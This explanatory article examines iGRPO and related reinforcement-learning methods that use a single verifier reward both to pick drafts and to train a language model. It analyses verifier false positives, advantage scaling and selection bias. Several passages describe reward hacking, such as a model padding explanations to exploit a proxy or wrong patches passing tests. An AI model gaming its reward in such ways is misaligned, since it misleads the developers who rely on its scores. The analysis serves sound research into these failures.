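# Using the Same Reward to Select Drafts and to Train a Language Model

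## How a reward selects answers and how it trains a model

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes answers, some procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Developers also commonly use the reward without training the model, by having it write several answers to one question and keeping only the one with the highest reward. A few methods combine the two uses in a single training step. In *iGRPO*, Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2026) let a model write several drafts, pick the best one with "the same scalar reward signal used for optimization", add that draft to the prompt, and train the model on the answers it writes next.

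Rewards contain mistakes. Using the same reward both to select drafts and to train the model might make those mistakes do more damage than using it only once, or the second use might add no damage. Determining which is true requires some detail about how each use works.

### Policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy, which is a probability distribution over answers to a given prompt. Sampling from it twice may produce two different answers. Training moves probability from some answers to others. Since the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, making an answer more likely means making its tokens more likely at their positions in the answer.

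A scalar reward is a single number for a whole answer. Often it takes only two values. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives a maths answer 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Some rewards use a finer scale. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a written proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has small gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal error.

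The number comes from one of three sources:

- A rule-based verifier is an ordinary program. It compares the final answer with a reference answer, runs submitted code against tests, or passes a formal proof to a proof checker.
- A reward model is a neural network that predicts how good an answer is. Developers often train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, by minimising −log σ(R(better) − R(worse)), where R is the network's score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
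- A judge is a general-purpose language model with instructions to grade, often against a list of criteria. A program reads the score off its written verdict.

"Verifier" on its own can mean any procedure that checks an answer and returns a score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that training on pairs constrains only the differences between scores, so a reward of 2.3 means nothing by itself. This limitation matters little for selecting drafts or training the model, since both only compare answers to the same prompt.

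### The proxy and the true reward

A verifier returns a proxy for the true reward, which is what the designers want to measure, and the two differ in mundane ways. A checker that matches strings may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". A verifier can also accept a wrong answer, which is called a false positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and reports examples from every source of reward. An automated attacker found incorrect patches that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. Some judges approved a response consisting of one colon. Even a perfect check of the final answer is a proxy if the designers care about sound reasoning, because a model can reach the right number through wrong steps.

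Reward hacking occurs when optimisation exploits this gap. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that this condition is almost impossible to meet over the set of all stochastic policies, where either the proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards must be constant. A training run visits very few of these policies, so the theorem does not establish how often hacking occurs in practice.

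*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy in a way that leaves the true reward below that of a base policy. Its example is traffic control with average speed as the proxy. The optimised cars block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moves freely and average speed rises, but the cars on the ramps do not move. In everyday usage, "reward hacking" also covers cases where such tricks raise the proxy while the true reward stays flat.

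Researchers usually can't measure how far a proxy reward drifts from the true reward, because they don't have the true reward for each answer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can compute it. The model explains why a set of access-control rules allowed or blocked a request, and the program can identify exactly which features of the request settle the decision. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a weaker proxy reward, which checks only whether the features in the explanation are sufficient to settle the decision. Naming extra features never makes an explanation less sufficient, so the model learned to include unnecessary ones. One explanation from late in training cites eight features when three settle the decision. After 150 steps, the proxy reward was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731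 to 0.667 on cases outside the training set. When they trained from the same starting point on the true reward instead, it rose to 0.871 on average, which shows that the task was learnable and that the proxy reward caused the decline.

### One training step with numbers

iGRPO builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older standard method, PPO, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt as its yardstick.

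Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem and the verifier accepts three. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, their mean is 0.375 and their standard deviation is 0.484. Each answer's advantage is its distance from the mean in units of the standard deviation:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An accepted answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29 and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. (Some code divides by n − 1 rather than n when computing the standard deviation, which gives +1.21 and −0.72.) The optimiser then raises the probability of every token in the three accepted answers and lowers the probability of every token in the five rejected ones, in proportion to these advantages. All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so a pointless or mistaken step in an accepted answer is rewarded as much as the step that solved the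 problem.

Clipping and a KL penalty limit the size of the change. GRPO clips the update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time, and the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards a reference copy of the model.

The push on each answer depends on how many others the verifier accepted:

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
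| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When only one answer in a group is accepted, it gets about twice the push that each answer gets when three are accepted. This is sensible if the answer is a rare correct solution to a hard problem. But if it is a false positive, the verifier's mistake gets the largest push in the table. The formula does not account for whether an answer is actually correct, and as Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

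When all eight answers get the same score, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Hatamizadeh and colleagues follow the usual convention and set the advantages to 0, so the model learns nothing from that group. Such groups are common. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With no worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model got 0.08% of answers right, so the chance that all eight answers in a group were wrong was 0.994. At that rate, the model would have learned from about 40 of the 6,400 groups sampled in a 200-step run. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, and the model could then learn from about 80% of groups.

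The same thing happens when scores reach the top of the scale. Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the right decision word, "allow" or "block". Almost every answer soon scored full marks, and 137 of 150 steps gave no learning signal, although the explanations were still poor.

Skipping these groups has a benefit. Plain REINFORCE, an older method without the group comparison, makes every answer less likely when all of them are wrong. Xiong and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each method and measured average scores on three maths benchmarks of 53.9% for REINFORCE and 56.3% for GRPO. In their ablations, most of that difference came from the all-wrong prompts, and very little came from dividing by the standard deviation.

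### Best-of-N

Selection is simpler than training. In best-of-N, the model writes N answers, the verifier scores them, and the developer keeps the top scorer. With a two-valued reward, several answers often tie, so the procedure needs a tie-breaking rule, such as picking at random. Selection doesn't change the model's weights, so the model must write N answers again for every new question.

The gains can be large. Hou sampled 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions from the untrained model. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time. Majority voting, which submits the most frequent answer and needs no verifier, reached 45.5%, and best-of-32 with a perfect verifier reached 77.2%. No selection method could do better on these samples, because none of the 32 answers to the remaining questions was right. With an imperfect verifier, the selected answer's score tends to overstate its quality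 for purely statistical reasons.

Arunkumar and colleagues use one quantity, selection error, to describe how a verifier's mistakes affect both procedures. It is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two answers, with ties counting half. A wrong preference can make best-of-N select the wrong answer, and it can also flip the sign of an advantage in training. The two uses are therefore likely to share mistakes when they share a verifier. The reward for sufficient features has a selection error of 0.208, while the reward for the decision word alone has 0.504, about the same as choosing at random.

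### Where one reward serves both purposes

The oldest arrangement is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Xiong and colleagues describe a version called RAFT in three steps:

1. Sample n answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score them and keep only those with the highest reward, typically the correct ones.
3. Fine-tune the model to make the kept answers more likely.

Repeating the cycle with the improved model is called expert iteration, a method that dates to 2017 work by Anthony and colleagues. In their work, a search procedure served as the expert. It found better moves than the policy could find alone, and the policy learned to imitate them. Here, sampling and filtering replace the search.

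In this scheme the selected answer becomes the training target, so it is debatable whether the reward acts twice. *DeepSeekMath* writes rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO as one formula, in which a coefficient scales how much each answer changes the model. In GRPO the coefficient depends on the advantage. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning it is 1 for a kept answer and 0 for a discarded one, so choosing the answer and computing the update are the same step. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the basic version scored 52.3%, and a refined version with clipping scored 56.1%, nearly the same as GRPO.

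The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends repeating this kind of training on randomly chosen answers as a control. If training on the answers the reward selected does no better, the selection is contributing nothing.

The two roles are easier to tell apart when the selected answer becomes part of the prompt. In iGRPO, the winning draft goes into the prompt, and the model trains only on what it writes after reading that draft. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) also puts reward-selected answers in the prompt but computes the update differently. When one attempt at a question succeeds and another fails, the method shows the model the successful attempt and has it recompute the probability of each token in the failed one. Training then moves the predictions the model makes without seeing the successful attempt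 towards those it makes after seeing it. In experiments where the environment returned only a scalar reward, this method reached 70.2% accuracy overall, against 66.6% for an improved GRPO. The reward affects the update through the choice of example, since no advantage computed from rewards enters the update. A false positive would therefore do harm by putting a bad example in the prompt.

Developers can also train a model with a reward and then use the same reward for best-of-N after training. *WebGPT* (2021), on an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, compared reinforcement learning, best-of-N and the two combined. With best-of-64, a model trained to imitate human demonstrations produced answers that people preferred to its single answers 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped slightly on its own but added little to best-of-N. *WebGPT*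 suggests this may be because both procedures optimise the same reward model, which is easy to over-optimise. This remains a conjecture because the experiment did not test selection with a separate reward model.

Shao and colleagues got much better results from a closely related arrangement. They trained a proof-writing model with a verifier model as its reward, and also trained it to grade proofs as that verifier does. At test time the proof-writing model wrote 64 proofs of a problem and graded each one 64 times. It then revised the highest-scoring proofs for up to 16 rounds. Human mathematicians graded the proofs it selected, and the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Reuse can evidently still produce good results when the verifier is good. But they did not compare the system with one that used an independent selector, so it is unclear whether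 reuse lowered the score.

### Does the second use add harm?

Training on a flawed reward is harmful even when that reward isn't used to select drafts, as the padded explanations show. The question about reuse is therefore whether selecting drafts with the same reward adds a harm that training alone did not cause.

iGRPO doesn't use a draft's score to compute the advantage, because the new answers get their own scores. This suggests that a lucky score for a draft should do little lasting damage. But a draft that was selected because of a trick could still do harm, since the trick is then in the prompt when the model writes the answers that are scored for training.

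The effect of a reward's errors depends on whether they are random or systematic. Random errors vary independently from answer to answer and tend to average out over many training updates, though one can still decide a single selection. A systematic error favours every answer with a certain feature, and the policy can learn to produce that feature. If the reward comes from the model itself, for instance from agreement with its own majority answer, it may favour the model's own mistakes. A clean test would keep the faulty reward and the number of sampled answers fixed, and change only whether that reward also picks the draft.

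## The iGRPO algorithm and what its experiments show

iGRPO changes one thing about GRPO: before the model writes the answers it will learn from, it reads its own best earlier attempt at the same question. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested the method on five models against GRPO and got higher average scores on all five, but none of their experiments separates the two uses of the reward.

### One training step

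At the start of each step the algorithm takes a snapshot of the policy, and this snapshot writes every answer in the step. For each question, the step then goes as follows:

1. The snapshot writes N drafts, seeing only the question.
2. The verifier scores each draft.
3. The algorithm keeps the draft with the highest reward (the "argmax") and discards the others.
4. It appends the kept draft to the question, which gives an augmented prompt.
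5. The snapshot writes G refinements, seeing the augmented prompt.
6. The same verifier scores the refinements, and the algorithm computes their advantages within this group of G.
7. The optimiser updates the policy on the refinements only.

The main experiments use four drafts (N = 4) and four refinements (G = 4) per prompt. Suppose the verifier accepts only the second draft. That draft goes into the prompt, the model writes four refinements, and the verifier accepts three of them. The four rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so each accepted refinement gets an advantage of +0.58 and the rejected one gets −1.73. iGRPO trains only on the four refinements, while GRPO with the same budget would train on all eight answers.

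Written out, the optimiser maximises

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σⱼ (1/|oⱼ|) Σₜ { min( rⱼₜ·Aⱼ , clip(rⱼₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aⱼ ) − β·KLⱼₜ } ]

where oⱼ is the j-th refinement, |oⱼ| is its length in tokens and Aⱼ is its advantage. The ratio rⱼₜ is the new policy's probability for token t divided by the snapshot's. ε sets the clipping range and β the strength of the KL penalty. The expectation E runs over questions, drafts and refinements. This is GRPO's objective with one substitution: every probability in it is conditional on the question plus the selected draft, where GRPO would use the question alone.

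No gradient passes through the drafts or the choice among them, so training never directly reinforces a draft for being selected. The policy could raise its reward by writing better refinements or by writing drafts that lead to better refinements, but the update trains it only to do the first. Training can still affect the drafts indirectly. The same weights generate both drafts and refinements, so a pattern reinforced in refinements will probably appear in the next step's drafts.

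iGRPO's stated aim is for the policy "to improve beyond its strongest prior attempt", but the advantage compares refinements only with each other, not with the draft. If a verifier gives partial credit, the selected draft might score 0.9 and its refinements 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The refinement that scored 0.3 would then get the largest positive advantage, although it is much worse than the draft. With a two-valued reward, no refinement can score higher than a draft that has already scored 1.

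### How often the selected draft passes

Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove one proposition about the method. Let V be the probability that the verifier accepts a single draft, assume the reward is 0 or 1, and assume the N drafts are independent. The selected draft scores 0 only if all N drafts fail, which has probability (1−V)^N. Its expected reward is therefore

E[R(selected draft)] = 1 − (1−V)^N

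This rises with V, so a policy that gets better at answering questions also supplies itself with better drafts. They call this the bootstrapping effect. Some values show how large it is:

| V | Selected draft passes, N = 4 | Selected draft passes, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.560 |
| 0.10 | 0.344 | 0.815 |
| 0.25 | 0.684 | 0.990 |
| 0.50 | 0.938 | >0.999 |
| 0.90 | >0.999 | >0.999 |

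The effect is largest on hard questions. With four drafts, raising V from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the expected reward of the selected draft from 0.344 to 0.590, while raising V from 0.5 to 0.6 increases it only from 0.938 to 0.974.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish everything in the discussion around it. R is the verifier's score, so a false positive counts as a success. The result is also about drafts, so it doesn't imply the paper's next claim, that the model learns "a *refinement function*" and does not merely copy. A model that always copied the selected draft would also satisfy the proposition.

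There is also a gap in the loop itself. V is the success rate when the model sees only the question, but the update trains the model on prompts that contain a draft. The proposition starts from "if optimization increases V", and nothing in the objective guarantees this. Whether practice at refining makes the model better at answering from scratch is an empirical matter. The benchmark results suggest that it does, since Hatamizadeh and colleagues use drafts only in training. At test time the model sees the bare question and answers once. (It could hardly do otherwise with this verifier, which needs a reference answer to pick a draft.)

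The formula also shows how often the procedure selects a bad draft. When the verifier rejects all four drafts, they tie at 0 and the argmax still puts one of them into the prompt, because the algorithm has no minimum score and no option to leave the draft out. For a question with V = 0.1, this happens 66% of the time. Ties are just as common at the top score. If three drafts pass, the reward doesn't distinguish the one with the best reasoning. With a two-valued reward, "best draft" therefore means any draft the verifier accepted, or any draft if it accepted none.

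### The prompt and the reward

The augmented prompt doesn't reveal the draft's score. The instructions tell the model to treat any feedback or earlier draft "as guidance, not as ground truth", to fix mistakes and fill gaps, and to "not repeat the draft verbatim." The verifier checks only the final answer, so a refinement that copies an accepted draft word for word earns the same reward as one that improves the argument.

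The instructions make sense for a failed draft, but by the table's figures, fewer selected drafts fail as the model improves, until failures are rare. On a question that the model answers correctly half the time, 94% of selected drafts have already passed. Most of the training signal on such a question must come from cases where the model was shown an accepted answer and some of its refinements still failed.

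The paper's main text defines the reward as accuracy alone, 1 if the extracted answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise. But the appendix, in its settings for the 7-billion-parameter models, lists two reward functions, "accuracy" and "format", each with weight 1. Hatamizadeh and colleagues don't explain the difference, and it matters for reuse. If the format reward is also 0 or 1 and the algorithm adds the two, a wrong answer in the right format scores 1, the same as a right answer in the wrong format. The two would then be equal both in draft selection and in the advantage calculation. When all drafts are wrong, the format reward alone would determine which one is given to the model next. The proposition, which assumes a reward of 0 or 1, would no longer apply to the total.

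The length limits may be another flaw. Answers are limited to 4,096 tokens in training but 65,000 in evaluation. A solution that hits the training limit usually has no final answer to extract, so the verifier would reject it even if the reasoning was correct so far. This would penalise long solutions twice, once when the algorithm chooses a draft and again when it scores the refinements. The stated maximum prompt length is 1,024 tokens, but it is unclear whether this covers only the question or also the draft. If it includes the draft, many drafts wouldn't fit.

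The KL coefficient β is 0 in the main experiments, so no penalty keeps the policy near the original model. Clipping still limits each update, but not how far the policy can move over many updates.

### Results with eight samples per question

In the main comparison, every method gets eight samples per question. GRPO trains on all eight, while iGRPO uses four for drafts and four for refinements. All models train for one pass over MATH, a set of 7,500 competition problems. The score is the average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, which range from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year.

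| Base model | Before training | GRPO | iGRPO | iGRPO minus GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 29.65 | 41.08 | 45.04 | +3.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.82 (printed as 61.93) | 68.29 | 69.87 | +1.58 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | 74.83 | 75.02 | 76.07 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.47 | 71.29 | 73.02 | +1.73 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-14B | 75.41 | 76.73 | 78.00 | +1.27 |

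One of the paper's printed averages is wrong. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's larger R1, the paper gives 61.93 before training, but the six scores in the same row average 67.82. The text repeats the wrong figure and so reports a gain of more than six points for GRPO. The actual gain is about half a point, and iGRPO's is about two points. Before training, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of OpenMath-Nemotron, NVIDIA's maths models, also have identical scores on five of the six benchmarks, which looks like a copying error. Neither problem affects the comparison between GRPO and iGRPO.

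In that comparison, iGRPO scored higher on all six benchmarks for all five models. The six scores for each model come from the same trained weights, so the 30 results are not independent, but even five wins out of five models would be fairly unlikely if the methods were equally good.

iGRPO's gains mostly don't match the explanation given by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, who argue that it helps most on hard problems, where a nearly correct attempt fails through a small late error. Nemotron-H-8B, a general-purpose model, had the largest gain. Its biggest improvements over GRPO were on GSM8K (81.93 to 91.26) and on MATH500 (73.13 to 78.80), a test set drawn from the same source as the training problems. Its two AIME scores rose by 1.39 and 0.55 points. For the distilled 7B model, just over half of the average gain comes from AMC, a competition set of fewer than a hundred problems, where the score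 rose from 90 to 95. The 14B version fits the explanation better, with a gain of 3.80 points on AIME 2024.

Two other methods that have the model work on its own answers did nearly as well as iGRPO. In Self-Verification, the model learns to solve problems and to check its solutions. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), it learns from its first answers and from refinements that follow written critiques. Self-Verification averaged 42.86 on Nemotron-H-8B and 69.08 on the distilled 7B model. Critique-GRPO averaged 43.39 and 69.14, and iGRPO beat it by 0.73 points on the 7B model.

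The test scores average over many sampled answers (64 runs for AIME, eight for the rest), which reduces the noise from sampling but not the variation between training runs. The KL ablation gives a rough idea of that variation. On the distilled 7B model, β values of 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 gave averages of 69.87, 70.23, 69.31 and 69.91. These averages show no trend with β, so most of the 0.92-point range is probably chance. The gains over GRPO in the table are all larger than this range, though only slightly for OpenMath-Nemotron-7B.

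iGRPO uses somewhat more compute than GRPO for the same number of samples. Its refinements can't start until the drafts are finished and scored, and a full run took 94.1 GPU hours, compared with 83.3 for GRPO.

The paper's headline scores come from a separate run, in which Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a stronger model, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, on a harder problem set. The model scored 85.62% on AIME 2024 and 79.64% on AIME 2025, which is 1.52 and 1.78 points higher than before training. It also gained 1.84 points on GPQA, a set of science questions, and 0.91 on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. Without a GRPO run on the same data, these results can't show how much the drafts contributed.

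These scores offer limited reassurance about bias. If reusing the reward caused rapid overfitting to the verifier, accuracy on new problems should fall, but it rose. A longer run is consistent with this, as OpenMath-Nemotron-14B averaged 78.24 after training on 94,000 problems, against 78.00 after training on MATH alone. But the benchmarks, like the reward, grade by final answer, so they would reveal whether a model had memorised the training problems but not whether it had learned to reach right answers through bad reasoning.

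### Ablations

The ablation most relevant to reusing the reward replaces the answer-matching program with a judge. GPT-5 scores each solution between 0 and 1, and this score both ranks the drafts and sets the advantages. On the distilled 7B model, the average rose from 69.87 to 70.81, with gains on all six benchmarks, from 0.40 points on MATH500 to 1.34 on Minerva. The benchmarks still measured accuracy against known answers, so the gain reflects more correct answers rather than just higher scores from the judge. However, the average gain is about as large as the range in the KL ablation.

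Hatamizadeh and colleagues suggest that partial credit lets a nearly correct draft be selected, and the model can then repair it. This is plausible, but partial credit also changes the training reward. When all four refinements are wrong, answer matching gives them identical scores, and the model learns nothing from the group. A judge would usually score them differently, so the model would still learn from them. The experiment changed selection and training at once, so the gain could come from either. Using the judge only for selection in one run and only for training in another would have separated the two effects. Comparing against plain GRPO with the same judge would also have helped, since the judge might improve any method.

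The sample-count ablation has a similar limitation. Splitting the budget evenly between drafts and refinements gave these averages on the distilled 7B model:

| Total samples | Drafts + refinements | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 + 2 | 67.79 |
| 8 | 4 + 4 | 69.87 |
| 16 | 8 + 8 | 70.17 |
| 32 | 16 + 16 | 70.33 |

With two drafts and two refinements, iGRPO did no better than the untrained model's 67.82. Gains were small beyond eight samples. Choosing the best of 16 drafts puts more selection pressure on the verifier than choosing the best of four, so it is mildly encouraging that accuracy didn't fall. But the refinement group grew at the same time, which makes the advantages less noisy and could hide a loss from harder selection. The verifier was also strict, and choosing the best of 16 with a judge or a reward model would be a much tougher test.

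Hatamizadeh and colleagues also added the drafting stage to two GRPO variants: DAPO, which changes the sampling and clipping rules, and GSPO, which clips whole answers instead of tokens. The average score rose from 69.74 to 70.93 with DAPO and from 69.20 to 70.31 with GSPO. Similar gains with three optimisers suggest that the benefit comes from the drafting stage rather than an interaction with GRPO's formula, but they don't show which part of the drafting stage matters.

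The last comparison concerns entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. Both methods started at 2.45 nats, equivalent to about 12 equally likely tokens. GRPO's entropy fell to 0.60 after 10% of training and 0.42 after 30%, then stayed there. iGRPO's was still 0.80 after 15%, reached 0.48 at 30% and ended at 0.44. The authors conclude that iGRPO explores for longer before it settles. The early difference is clear, but by 30% it is only about 1.6 equally likely tokens against 1.5. The two curves may also not be comparable, because iGRPO's refinement prompts include a draft and GRPO's prompts do not. The higher training rewards reported for iGRPO may not be comparable for the same reason, since a model that has just read an accepted answer should score better even if it has learned nothing.

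### The claim of separation

Hatamizadeh and colleagues contrast iGRPO with methods in which a model judges its own answers. They say external scoring maintains "a clearer separation between the model's generation process and the reward signal". This is correct but limited. A program selects the winning draft using a reference answer, and changes to the policy don't change that program. The term "self-feedback" in the paper's title is therefore slightly misleading, since the verifier judges the drafts that the model writes.

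In iGRPO, an external verifier scores the model's outputs, but the same verifier both selects drafts and rewards refinements. A trick that gets a draft selected can therefore earn reward again in the refinements. An accurate verifier makes this less likely, and exact matching on maths answers is fairly accurate. The protection would shrink if a developer kept the algorithm but used a less accurate external scorer.

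### Missing controls

Three experiments would have shown whether the reuse matters, and the paper contains none of them:

- **A different selector.** Keep the training reward, but let another verifier choose the draft. If reuse does harm, accuracy should rise when the two verifiers make different mistakes. Hou degraded one verifier and measured its effects on selection and on training separately, but in a setting where the selected answer never enters a prompt.
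- **A random draft.** Sample four drafts as before and insert one at random, so that only the selection changes.
- **The rate of copying.** Count how often a refinement repeats the draft's final answer, separately for accepted and rejected drafts. A model that repeats rejected answers as readily as accepted ones isn't checking them.

*ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest published evidence on random drafts. The model writes eight solutions to a problem and takes a GRPO update on them. One of the eight is then picked at random and added to the prompt. The updated model writes eight refinements, and a second update follows. Both updates use the same pass-or-fail check as the reward, which plays no part in choosing the draft.

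This also improved answers to the bare question. Jiao and colleagues report the chance that at least one of four answers is right, averaged over five maths benchmarks. On Qwen3-4B, it was 65.57% for their method and 62.22% for GRPO. On OLMo3-7B, it was 64.22% and 62.45%. So a model can benefit from practice at refinement even when the reward hasn't picked the draft, and some of iGRPO's gain may come from this practice. It's hard to say how much, because Jiao and colleagues also train on the first attempts, which iGRPO doesn't, and they never ran a version with the best draft.

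The two designs give the model different practice. On a question the model gets right half the time, a random draft is wrong in 50% of cases, and the best of four is wrong in 6%. Jiao and colleagues chose random drafts partly so that the model would mostly repair errors early in training and mostly polish correct solutions later, as its drafts improved. They tracked the share of wrong drafts that refinement fixed and the share of correct drafts that it broke. The share of correct drafts broken fell almost to zero in the later half of training, while for the GRPO baseline it stayed more than five times as high as at their method's best checkpoint. A low share of broken drafts could come from careful checking or from copying, so it is hard to interpret without the share of wrong drafts fixed. Reporting both for iGRPO would require no new training runs, because the algorithm already scores the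 refinements that would be counted.

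## Why the top-scoring draft is worse than its score

A selected draft that passes the verifier may still be wrong. The chance of this depends on the verifier's error rate and the difficulty of the question. Basic probability theory is enough to calculate it for a single selection before any training.

### Verifiers that accept or reject

Let p be the probability that a draft is correct, and a the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong draft. Assume for now that it accepts every correct draft. Then an accepted draft is correct with probability

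p / (p + (1−p)a)

N doesn't appear in this formula. If several drafts pass, they tie, and one chosen at random is as likely to be correct as any single accepted draft.

Suppose the model solves a hard question 2% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct draft and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 20 correct ones and 49 wrong ones pass, so only 29% of accepted drafts are correct. On an easier question that the model solves 60% of the time, the same verifier passes 600 correct drafts and 20 wrong ones, so 97% of accepted drafts are correct. The verifier's error rate is the same on both questions, but the model writes far fewer correct drafts for the hard one.

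Sampling more drafts leaves these percentages unchanged and makes it more likely that something passes. For the hard question:

| Drafts N | No draft passes | Correct draft selected | Wrong draft accepted and selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 75% | 7% | 18% |
| 16 | 32% | 20% | 48% |
| 64 | 1% | 29% | 70% |

The last column is also the gap between the selected draft's average score and its average correctness. It grows from 0.05 for a single draft to 0.48 for the best of 16, although the verifier's error rate on each draft stays the same.

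Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a more general version in which the verifier can also reject correct drafts. If the verifier rejected half of the correct drafts, the 29% would fall to 17%. As N grows, the chance of getting a correct answer rises towards this percentage but never exceeds it.

A false-positive rate of 5% is too high for some verifiers and much too low for others. Iyengar compared the original tests for HumanEval, a set of Python problems, with a more thorough set. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, wrong programs passed more often when they came from models that were better at the task (a rank correlation of 0.97). So the false-positive rate also depends on the model that writes the answers, and may rise as a policy improves. At a rate of 31%, the 97% for the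 easier question would drop to 83%.

Language-model judges did worse on competition maths. A randomly chosen judge from a panel of eight accepted 51% of wrong answers and 93% of correct ones. Most of the errors were not random, since a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls therefore didn't help, and the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose slightly to 53%. On the GPQA science questions, nine calls cut the rate by about a quarter, which suggests that more of the errors there were random.

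### Many questions at once

Increasing N raises the share of wrong drafts among those accepted across a whole training set, even though it doesn't change that share on any one question. Easy questions usually yield an accepted draft within the first few samples, so extra samples mostly add accepted drafts on hard questions, where more of them are wrong. Suppose a draft has a 60% chance of being correct on half the questions and a 2% chance on the other half, and 5% of wrong drafts pass on both. Of the selected drafts that passed, 10% are wrong at N = 1, 17% at N = 4 and 31% at N = 16.

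Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in real data. They grouped maths questions by how many attempts the model needed before the verifier accepted one, and asked human experts to check a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% to be false positives where two attempts were enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. The paper is mainly concerned with lucky guesses, where the final answer is right but the logic is broken, which probably explains the high rates. Two language-model judges checked the same answers and found far fewer false positives. On the hardest group, one put the rate at 24.4% and the other at 12.6%, so a developer who used either judge to audit the verifier would have underestimated the rate by at least half.

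They also tested an extreme case by replacing 20% of the reference answers with "0". For most of these questions, only a wrong answer can now pass, so extra samples can only do harm. The model produced an answer matching the false reference in 4.3% of cases with two samples and 28.1% with 16.

Whether extra samples are worth drawing depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an accepted wrong answer is worth −1, and no answer is worth 0. In the half-easy, half-hard example, the average value is 0.28 at N = 1, peaks at 0.41 at N = 4 and falls to 0.32 at N = 16. By then, extra samples no longer improve results on the easy questions but still add false positives on the hard ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the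 harm from false positives.

### Graded scores and the optimizer's curse

With a graded reward, the top score is too high on average even if the reward is unbiased. Suppose a draft's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of the top score, and the top-scoring draft has a true value of about 1.25.

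| Drafts N | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

In general, a draft's expected true value is its score multiplied by σ²(value) / (σ²(value) + σ²(error)), where σ² is the variance. A noisier reward makes this fraction smaller.

As N grows, the top-scoring draft's score overstates its true value by more, but its true value also rises. Choosing the top scorer out of 16 drafts is still much better than choosing at random, which gives an average true value of 0, though worse than choosing with a perfect scorer, which would give 1.77.

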